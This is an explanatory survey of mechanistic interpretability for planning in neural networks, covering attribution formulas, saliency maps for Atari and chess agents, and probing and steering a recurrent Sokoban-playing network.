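# Mechanistic interpretability of planning and long-horizon reasoning in neural networks

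## What planning is and what attribution measures

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the steps by which the network picks a chess move or continues a sentence, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. They examine the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output, and change some of them to see what happens.

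Some interpretability methods come from an earlier line of work, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes as centered on the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" The model was typically a classifier, a network that takes one input, such as a photograph, and returns one label. Planning is harder to explain because the reason for the present action may lie in a step the network has yet to take.

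In a simple puzzle, a robot stands in a straight corridor. The exit is three steps to its left, behind a locked door, and the key is two steps to its right. The robot's battery lasts for eight steps. Fetching the key first takes seven steps, two to reach the key and five to walk back to the exit. If the robot starts with even one step to the left, it needs nine, and the battery runs out before it gets out. The correct first move is therefore away from the exit, and its benefit comes only at the seventh step.

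Planning means choosing an action now by representing and comparing the outcomes of later actions. The horizon of a plan or prediction is the number of steps it extends ahead, which is seven here. If the battery lasted only six steps, the robot would have enough charge to reach the key or the exit, but not both. The lock and the battery are interacting constraints because meeting one changes what the other allows, so they cannot be checked one at a time.

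### Four parts of a planner

A system that solves the puzzle by planning may contain four separate things. The first is a plan representation, which in a neural network is activity that encodes future actions or states, such as two steps to the right and then five to the left. The second is a transition model, which encodes how an action changes the state. For example, a step to the right moves the robot one cell, uses one unit of charge and picks up the key if the robot lands on the key's cell. The third is an evaluation, which scores the candidate routes, so that the seven-step route counts as a success and the nine-step route as a failure. The fourth is a selection rule, which uses the scores to choose one action. A system performs search if it generates candidate continuations, evaluates them and drops the poor ones.

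Engineers sometimes build these parts in by hand. For example, the game-playing system MuZero runs an explicit search over a learned model of its environment. Other networks have no parts explicitly designed for planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of planning that can apply to one such network, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Under this definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The definition largely overlaps with the four parts but combines the transition model and the evaluation. Keeping these two separate is useful because a network might encode where every move leads without ever comparing two routes.

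The same first move can also come from a memorised rule, "if there is a key on the right, step right", so an observer who sees only that move cannot tell whether the network planned it. If the door is unlocked, a network that plans will step left, while one following the rule will still step right. But a longer rule that also mentions the door would produce the step left too, and long training can teach a network very long rules. Good behaviour on new puzzles is therefore evidence of planning but not proof, and the rest of the evidence has to come from inside the network.

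*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets out a test of this kind for language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The test applies to features, which are directions in the network's activations that each stand for one concept. A feature counts as a planning feature only if it encodes a token that the model has yet to write and that is absent from the prompt, and if it also influences the text leading up to that token. If it has an effect only at the position just before the token, the case counts as improvisation. Some cases stay undecided, for instance when an intervention at an earlier position turns the output into nonsense.

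### Attribution and its formulas

An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input, or one internal component, contributed to an output. Researchers usually draw the scores for a photograph or a game screen as a heatmap over the image.

The simplest form of attribution is the gradient. Suppose f(x) is the output being studied, such as the network's score for "step right", and x₁, x₂ and so on are the parts of the input. The gradient for part i, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that part changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. One backward pass computes the gradients for all parts. They describe only the effects of small changes to the actual input.

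Integrated gradients take in more. The method, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, compares the input x with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they divide among the parts the whole difference between the two outputs.

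Shapley values come from game theory, where they share out a joint cost among players. To apply them to a network, switch the features of the input on one at a time, in random order, and note how much the output changes when feature i joins. The average over all orders is that feature's Shapley value. With N for the set of all features and v(S) for the output when only the features in S are on, the formula is

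φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

Attribution scores depend on what it means for a feature to be "off". In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compare several common definitions and find that they give very different scores. One definition sets the missing features to their baseline values. Another averages the model's output over the training examples that match the input on the remaining features. In one of their examples, the second definition gives two features equal credit even though the model ignores one of them, because the two are correlated in the data.

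Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every such method rests on assumptions about the baseline, the meaning of absence or something similar. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Choosing a baseline is especially difficult for a planner because removing part of the input can change the puzzle. A corridor without a key has its own best plan or none at all, so the scores compare two puzzles instead of showing how the network solved the original.

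### Reading activations and changing them

Other tools work on activations directly. A probe is a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's activations. A linear probe computes a score wₖ · g for each possible answer k, where g is the vector of activations and wₖ is a vector of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. A researcher could use one to test whether, before the robot has moved, its activations already contain the direction of its third step.

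Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves its activations, and inserts some of them into the Colosseum run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark, since only the landmark differs between the two prompts. Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component or a piece of activity to see what fails, usually by setting the activations to zero or to their average over a dataset. Steering changes activations to produce a predicted change in behaviour. For example, adding the pattern that an unlocked door produces should send the robot left.

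All these methods require researchers to choose what to read or change, and single neurons are a poor choice because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to split activations into many features, of which few are active at once. The split loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 reduced its text prediction to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A circuit is a set of connected features or other components that together carry out a computation.

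A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, both encode the robot's battery charge, but only h₁ affects its choice of move. A probe can read the charge perfectly from h₂, yet changing h₂ has no effect on the robot. Because probes find correlations, Sharkey and colleagues would use them only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note the same limitation in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

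A probe can also appear to find a plan that the network doesn't encode. If a robot always behaves the same way in the same corridor, a powerful enough probe could compute its third step from the position of the key, even if the network encodes only the first. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by training similar probes on the raw description of the board and comparing the results. If the probe on the activations does much better, the network has done some of the computation itself. Patching, ablation or steering can then test whether the network acts on the result.

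### Two rules with the same attributions

Suppose a network outputs f = 1 if the robot can get out and f = 0 if it can't, based on two conditions, a and b. In one corridor, a means that the key is within reach and b that the battery has enough charge. The robot needs both, so f = ab. In another corridor, a means that the door is unlocked and b that the robot already holds the key. Either is enough, so f = a + b − ab. In both cases, a and b are true in the actual input and false in the baseline. Preconditions of a plan combine in the first way and alternative routes to a goal in the second, so an account of a planner should at least distinguish the two.

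Shapley values average each condition's effect over the two orders in which the conditions can be switched on. When the robot needs both conditions, the first changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each condition comes second in one order, so each gets 1/2. When either condition is enough, the first raises the output to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in one order, so each again gets 1/2.

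Integrated gradients give the same result. Along the line from (0,0) to (1,1), both conditions equal α. The gradient of ab with respect to a is b, which equals α on this line, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/2. The gradient of a + b − ab with respect to a is 1 − b, or 1 − α, and its integral is also 1/2. The calculation for b is identical.

| Measure, with both conditions true | Needs both: ab | Either is enough: a + b − ab |
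|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of a and b | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Plain gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Change in output after removing one condition | −1 | 0 |
| Interaction term | +1 | −1 |

More computing power would not help. Sundararajan and Najmi list two properties that people commonly ask of an attribution: features that play the same role get the same score, and the scores add up to the difference from the baseline. Any method with both properties has to give 1/2 and 1/2 here. It would give the same scores for the plain average (a + b)/2, in which the conditions do not interact. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) relates this to Shapley values, which split the effect of each interaction equally among the features involved. The formula ab has a single joint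 effect of +1, so each condition gets 1/2. In a + b − ab, each condition has an effect of 1 by itself and the two share a joint effect of −1, so each gets 1 − 1/2, and the scores do not show that the joint effect has the opposite sign.

The plain gradient differs between the two rules, but a score of zero for both conditions is also what a network would get if it ignored them. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this problem with a small network whose output levels off once its inputs add up to more than 1. With both inputs on, the gradient is zero and so is the effect of removing either one. The gradient also depends on how the output varies for input values between 0 and 1, which no actual corridor has.

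What does separate the two rules is the interaction term,

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

which comes to 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when the robot needs both conditions and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either is enough. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, measured interactions between pairs of features in language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, using planted rules whose form was known in advance. The scale of the output turned out to matter. Where the probabilities lay close to 0 or 1, converting them to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) made it easier to recover pairs of which either is enough, and harder to recover pairs of which both are needed. Two conditions take only four queries, one for each combination, but the price rises fast with the number of conditions. Ten conditions make 45 pairs and 1,024 on-off combinations,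 and how two of them interact may depend on the other eight.

Ablation has a different problem with the second rule. Removing a drops the output to 0 when the robot needs both conditions, but changes nothing when either is enough, because b is still present. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) gives the example "This movie is boring and disappointing", where the negative effect that the two adjectives share disappears only when both are masked. Components inside networks can be redundant in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads (attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text), which become active when researchers disable the main ones. In one study, such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the main heads looked far less important than they were.

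An ablation may therefore have no effect either because the network does not use the component or because something else can stand in for it. Patching in both directions helps distinguish these cases. If a circuit needs all its components, copying activations from a corrupted run into a clean one reveals each of them, since corrupting any one spoils the result. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run reveals every component of a circuit in which any one is enough to restore the result. Patching in only one direction will find all the components of some circuits but only some of the components of others.

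### Where attribution does well

Attribution can still beat the alternatives on single decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees. An input might describe a car by ten fields, such as brand, colour and price, and the tree used one to four of them. They kept only copies that followed their tree on more than 95% of held-out inputs. Some copies also learned to explain their answers truthfully, some learned to cite irrelevant fields with confidence, and the rest learned no explanations. A stronger language model then proposed a rule based on ten inputs with their answers and the output of at most one interpretability method, and another model applied that rule to new inputs.

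For the copies without explanations, predictions based on the ten answers alone were 75.0% correct. Gradients raised this to 77.9%, and relevance patching, a refinement of the gradient, raised it to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoder features, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which translates intermediate activations into words) brought no improvement. For the copies with truthful explanations, prompting them for a reason worked best, at 81.8%, but this fell to 73.1% for the copies with misleading explanations. Attribution helped more with finding the right fields. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and spurious fields, relevance patching scored 78.4, compared with 61.6 for the answers alone.

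Zhong and colleagues also checked how much the scores depended on whether a field was part of the hidden rule. After controlling for the field's identity and value, being part of the rule explained a further 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores and 19% in plain-gradient scores. For the other methods, it explained about 2% or less. Logit-lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the rule used it.

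With trees of four fields, relevance patching still identified the fields much better than the answers alone did (56.7 against 34.0), but it raised prediction accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%, where guessing gets about half. This is partly because a tree of this depth has 15 branching points, each with its own condition, and ten examples are too few to determine them all. The result therefore does not isolate the effect of confusing "needs both" with "either is enough", though it is what one would expect from scores that identify which fields matter to a decision but not how they combine. The conditions were also favourable, since the fields had labels, the rules were short, and no answer had to be chosen with a later one in mind.

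A planner's choices must prepare for later ones. They depend on conditions that interact, some of which concern steps the network has represented internally but not yet taken. It is an open question which attribution tools can still find a record of future steps, a transition model, an evaluation and a selection rule in a network that has them, and what other analysis is needed where those tools fail.

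## Heatmaps for agents that play Atari games and chess

A game-playing agent is a program that repeatedly observes the state of a game and chooses an action. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, such as points. Many agents are neural networks with two outputs: a policy, which gives each available action a probability, and a value, which estimates the reward still to come. A network that computes these outputs from an Atari screen has much the same structure as an image classifier, so in the mid-2010s researchers began to apply attribution tools from image classification to game-playing agents. They call the resulting heatmaps saliency maps, and the high-scoring regions salient.

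### Blurring parts of the screen

The earliest maps for agents used gradients. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found these hard to interpret and proposed an alternative. They blur one small patch of the current frame, run the network again and measure how far its outputs move. With I for the original frame and I′ for the frame with a blur centred on pixel (i, j), the scores are

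policy: S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

value: S(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

where π is the list of raw action scores, before the network converts them to probabilities, and V is the value. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction produces one map for the policy and one for the value. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain, whereas covering it with a grey square would put a new object on the screen.

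Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to describe the agents' strategies in detail. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. Before the shot, little except the agent's own paddle was salient, and afterwards only the ball was. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and can score quickly by opening a tunnel that lets the ball bounce around behind the wall. The far left of the wall suddenly became salient for the value output and stayed salient for the next 70 frames. They interpreted this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

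Greydanus and colleagues also tested the maps on a case with a known answer. They added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained some agents with these hints and others with random pixels in the same place. The two groups looked alike in play, but the maps clearly highlighted the hints for the first group. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5% judged the agent without real hints to be more robust, and 58.1% did so after seeing the maps. This test showed that the maps could identify a location on the screen, but Greydanus and colleagues did not test by experiment their accounts of what the agents were going to do in Pong and Breakout.

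### Scores for a single chess move

The blur formulas respond to anything that affects the game in general. Removing a queen from a chessboard changes the value of most moves, whether or not the queen has anything to do with the move the program chose. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to score pieces for one chosen move, â. It needs a value Q(s, a) for every legal move a in position s. Removing a piece gives a new position s′ with new values, and the piece's score S follows from

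P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The first line turns the values into shares that add up to 1. Δp is the share that the chosen move loses when the piece is removed, so a piece that helps all moves equally scores zero. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the other moves' shares change relative to one another, so K is low for pieces that mainly affect other moves. S is high only if both Δp and K are high.

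Suppose three legal moves have values 2, 1 and 0, and the program picks the first, whose share is 0.67. If removing a piece lowers all three values by 1, the shares stay the same and the piece scores 0. If removing the piece lowers only the chosen move's value, from 2 to 0, that move's share drops to 0.21 and the piece scores 0.62. If removing it raises only the worst move's value, from 0 to 2, the piece scores 0.36, but would score 0.39 if K were fixed at 1. The penalty for irrelevance is small in this example, but Puri and colleagues found that the combined score matched expert judgement better than either part alone.

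For that comparison, three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered in each of 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the majority's choices better than those from two older formulas did. In a second test, forty weaker players each tried fifteen puzzles. They solved 72.4% with SARFA maps and 56.7% with no map, but only 40.8% with maps based on the formula of Greydanus and colleagues and 24.6% with maps based on the plain drop in Q.

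These tests measure whether a map highlights the pieces that people find important or helpful, not how the program chose its move. The program was mainly Stockfish, which explicitly searches through future moves, so its values already reflect many later positions. In one puzzle, it sacrifices its queen, and SARFA highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. Puri and colleagues explain that the enemy king has to capture the queen, the rook then gives checkmate, and the bishop guards the king's escape square. The map shows the three pieces, but the sequence of moves comes from the researchers' own analysis of the position.

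SARFA also cannot score an empty square, even one where a piece will land on the next move. Because it removes one piece at a time, it can miss redundant pieces, as ablation can.

### Testing what people read into the maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. These papers made 46 claims based on the maps. Every claim treated the salient regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with any further experiment. Some could hardly have been tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

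Atrey and colleagues rewrote such claims in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then changed the game state and checked whether the saliency changed as the claim implied. Shifting the whole wall of bricks in Breakout creates a valid screen, whereas blurring can create screens that never occur in play. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar and computed three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, blurring and masking whole objects.

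The Breakout hypothesis was that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and steers the ball towards it. If so, the high saliency scores should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the wall, but they did not. Saliency around the tunnel weakened after a shift to the left and strengthened after a shift to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

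In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The game is deterministic, so the agent might have been using the score to decide where to go next. To test this, Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent played worse to differing degrees, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score over time was nearly the same as in the normal game. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

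The last hypothesis was that the agent notices nearby enemies and avoids them. Enemies close to the player seemed more salient to a human observer. But over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its object saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, it stayed between −0.06 and 0.04. The blur maps showed a weak correlation in the expected direction during ordinary play (−0.19 to −0.32), but it also largely vanished under this intervention.

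These results count against the interpretations more than against the maps. The displayed score did affect the Amidar agent, as its saliency suggested, but the map did not show how. An agent that had learned to aim only at tunnels on one side could also produce the Breakout result, so the test refutes the general claim but not this narrower one. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses that experiments must then test. They add that repeatedly changing the game would not work well for agents with recurrent memory, which can carry over information from earlier states. This is a drawback for studying planning, since a network could keep a plan in such memory.

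### Tests on agents since then

Later researchers have combined maps with experiments from the start. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency on each object and tracked it during training. In Breakout, agents trained with two of the four algorithms ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with the other two. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the first group lost nearly all of its reward and the second almost none. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks affected neither group. In a version of Pong with two balls, agents more often went for the ball with the higher saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

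Here the maps did predict a weakness that ordinary game scores would have missed. Such weaknesses are common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents performed worse on most of 32 variations of 17 Atari games, even though the variations were meant to simplify the games.

An attribution score of zero can mislead too. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console as a program that supports gradients, so that researchers can check attributions against a fully known mechanism. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero because the cannon's position is a whole number, which an infinitesimal change in the input does not alter. With a smoothed version of the position, all of the attribution went to the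 cannon. This demonstration covers only the console, and Maier and colleagues leave trained agents to future work.

Other papers use Shapley values. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) applies them to a chess engine's evaluation by removing pieces from the board. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes explanations of an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to estimate the Shapley values for all three, since calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation. Although outcomes and predictions concern the future, the values are still assigned to features of the present state.

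### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. These methods are complete, so the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average. They are also linear, so if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The paper examines what can be inferred from such a score about how the output would change if the feature moved slightly from its actual value.

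Their theorem makes two assumptions. The feature varies continuously, with a baseline that reaches beyond the neighbourhood in question, and the model may be any function from a rich class that includes simple piecewise linear ones, as neural networks can. Now take any rule that uses the score to decide between two possible local behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls". Its specificity is the rate at which it recognises the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the rate at which it recognises the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

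specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves equality, so no such rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

An example with a single feature shows why. If the baseline is 0 and the actual value is 1, completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0). The function f(x) = x gets a score of 1. So does a function that climbs from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls with slope −1, because it also equals 1 at x = 1. The scores are the same even though the first function is rising near the actual input and the second is falling. In experiments on eight datasets, Shapley values and integrated gradients were almost always close to chance on such questions. Simpler local methods, such as the plain gradient, did better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

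Researchers can get around the theorem in several ways. If they know more about the model, for instance that it is linear, they can rely on the scores. The gradient is also reliable for small enough changes. Another option is to query the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations can detect a response to small changes in ten features with over 90% sensitivity, provided the model's output does not change too steeply.

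The theorem also does not cover blur maps or SARFA, whose scores do not have to add up to a particular total. It does not clearly apply to chess pieces either, because a piece is either on the board or off it. However, Shapley values for pieces still cannot distinguish cases where two pieces are both needed from cases where either is enough. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring features in groups.

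### Why a heatmap cannot show a future move

A heatmap can show which parts of the current input affect the current choice, so it is useful for studying a planner. If the key, the door and the battery gauge all affect the corridor robot's first step, its choice depends on the facts a plan would need.

A heatmap scores only the pixels or pieces that are present now, so it has no score for a later step in a plan, such as the robot's fifth. The exit might be salient because the robot has planned a route that ends there, or because it has learned a rule that involves the exit.

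Even perfect scores would not show whether a network plans ahead. One network could work out all seven steps and output the first, while another finds the first step in an enormous lookup table, and both could give the same output for every possible input. Blurring, removing pieces, gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values all depend only on how outputs vary with inputs, so they would produce identical maps for the two networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the main method that Beylier and colleagues used, passes scores backwards through the layers, so its maps could differ between the two, but it also produces only a score for each pixel. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, recommends circuit analysis for models that reason in several steps.

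Greydanus and colleagues did make one early attempt to study their agents' internal workings. The agents had a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network carries from one frame to the next. The researchers shrank these numbers by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball met the paddle. They called the result preliminary, because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test also measured only when the memory mattered, and they would have had to decode the memory to find out whether it contained future moves.

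## A recurrent network that solves Sokoban

Later researchers used probes to decode the memory of a network that plays Sokoban, then studied its weights directly. Their work provides one of the most detailed accounts of planning in a network that was not designed to plan.

### The puzzle and the network

Sokoban is played on a grid of walls and floor squares, where the player has to get four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead. The player cannot pull boxes, so many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out.

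Pushing one box can also block access to another. In one level designed by Bush and colleagues, the shortest route takes a box down into a corridor, which it then blocks. The player can't get behind the box to push it on to the target and can't reach another box either. Whether a push is good therefore depends on the other boxes and on where the player has to stand later.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a family of networks called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) on Sokoban. The best-studied version, DRC(3,3), has three convolutional recurrent layers. Each layer has a memory, called the hidden state, that is laid out like the board and holds 32 numbers for every square. "Convolutional" means that the layer updates each square's numbers from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. A channel is the grid formed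 by one of the 32 numbers across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

The DRC was trained with model-free reinforcement learning, so it had no built-in simulator of the game and was not trained to predict the next board. It received rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, and a small penalty for every step. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large network without recurrence and 84% for I2A, an agent that uses an explicit model of the game to simulate future moves. With seven boxes instead of four, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%.

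Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, and one of their tests was whether the network benefits from extra computation before acting. They made its actions have no effect for up to the first ten steps, so that it processed the same board repeatedly. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve. The result counts against the simplest alternative to planning, a fixed lookup table from boards to moves, because such a table would gain nothing from the extra steps. It doesn't show what the network computes during those steps.

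### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) on 8 × 8 boards and probed it for two concepts. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which a box will next leave the square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on the rest of the game, so the researchers could label them only after it ended.

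Each probe read only the 32 activations at one square in one layer. With 160 weights, it was far too small to work out a route by itself, yet it did much better than the same kind of probe on the raw board. Adding activations from the neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores what will happen at each square in the activations at that square.

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes developed from tick to tick. Arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often along several routes at once, which resembles a standard method, bidirectional search. In the corridor level, the arrows first ran down the corridor and then switched to a longer route that worked. The researchers designed these levels to make plans easy to see, but a broader measurement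 supports the examples. In 1,000 games where the agent had to stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved with the extra ticks.

To test whether the agent acts on these arrows, Bush and colleagues edited them. If wₖ is the weight vector that a probe learned for the answer k, and g the activations at a square, the edit is

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. They added the vector for "never" along the short route, and added the vector for the direction leading into the long route at its start. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels for the agent's route and 200 for a box's route.

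| Success rate of the edits | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size also worked surprisingly often, so some of these levels were easy to disrupt. The contrast was clearest in the third layer. In the paper's examples, the arrows on unedited squares also changed to form the longer route. The edit had therefore led the agent to form a new plan rather than just forcing a single move.

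Bush and colleagues also examined checkpoints from the first 50 million steps of training. The checkpoints whose plans the probes decoded well also gained the most from extra thinking time.

### Fifty steps ahead, and walking in circles

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC(3,3) and tested it on harder levels, where greedy play fails. Their box-direction probe read all three layers and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions, was 86.4%, compared with 72.3% for predicting the agent's own movements.

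They also used a more exact edit. With h for the activations and p for the probe's weight vector, the new activations are

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

This edit raises the probe's score for the chosen direction to α if it was lower, and sets the scores for the other directions to zero. On average, box-direction edits changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time. Edits often failed when the intended push would have trapped a box, so the researchers also calculated a best-case rate, which was 82.5%, by counting an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. For agent-direction edits, the average was 7.1% and the best case was 20.7%. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

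Six extra steps of computation also raised this network's solve rate, by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the network without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra computation seems to let the plan grow long enough to avoid greedy pushes that prevent the network from solving the rest of the level.

The network had also learned to obtain such time for itself. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step cost it reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "pacing" and recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. Several experiments suggest that the purpose is to gain computing time:

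- Plans were worse when a cycle began than at comparable moments without one (F1 of 51.1% against 68.1%), and they improved faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60.
- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
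- In versions trained with a "do nothing" action that cost less than a move, the agent replaced many of its circling steps with that action.

A heatmap would do little to explain a pacing step. It could show which squares influenced the step, but the step is useful because of the computation the network does in the meantime.

Other tools were of limited use on this network. A probe trained to predict the value output from the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation, probably by counting the squares on the agent's planned path, since the number of remaining steps almost determines the value. Probes at single squares did worse, and the researchers found no sign that these probes detected the values of different plans. Sparse autoencoders did not help either. Every interpretable feature they found already existed as a single channel, and their features for the agent's next action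 scored 5.9 points lower on F1 than the corresponding channels.

### From probes to path channels

The autoencoder result suggested that the channels themselves might be readable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and could label 75. In a channel for "box right", for instance, a high value at a square means a box on that square will later move right.

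| Group | Channels | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement, one direction each | 20 | 86.3% |
| Agent movement, one direction each | 10 | 53.2% |
| Movement in several directions combined | 29 | not given |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next action, spread over the board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Positions of targets, boxes or agent | 8 | not given |
| No label | 21 | not given |

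The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover about ten to fifty steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and the second push then moves to a short-term channel.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues removed what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The network therefore stores its plan mainly in the path channels, though the other channels contribute something.

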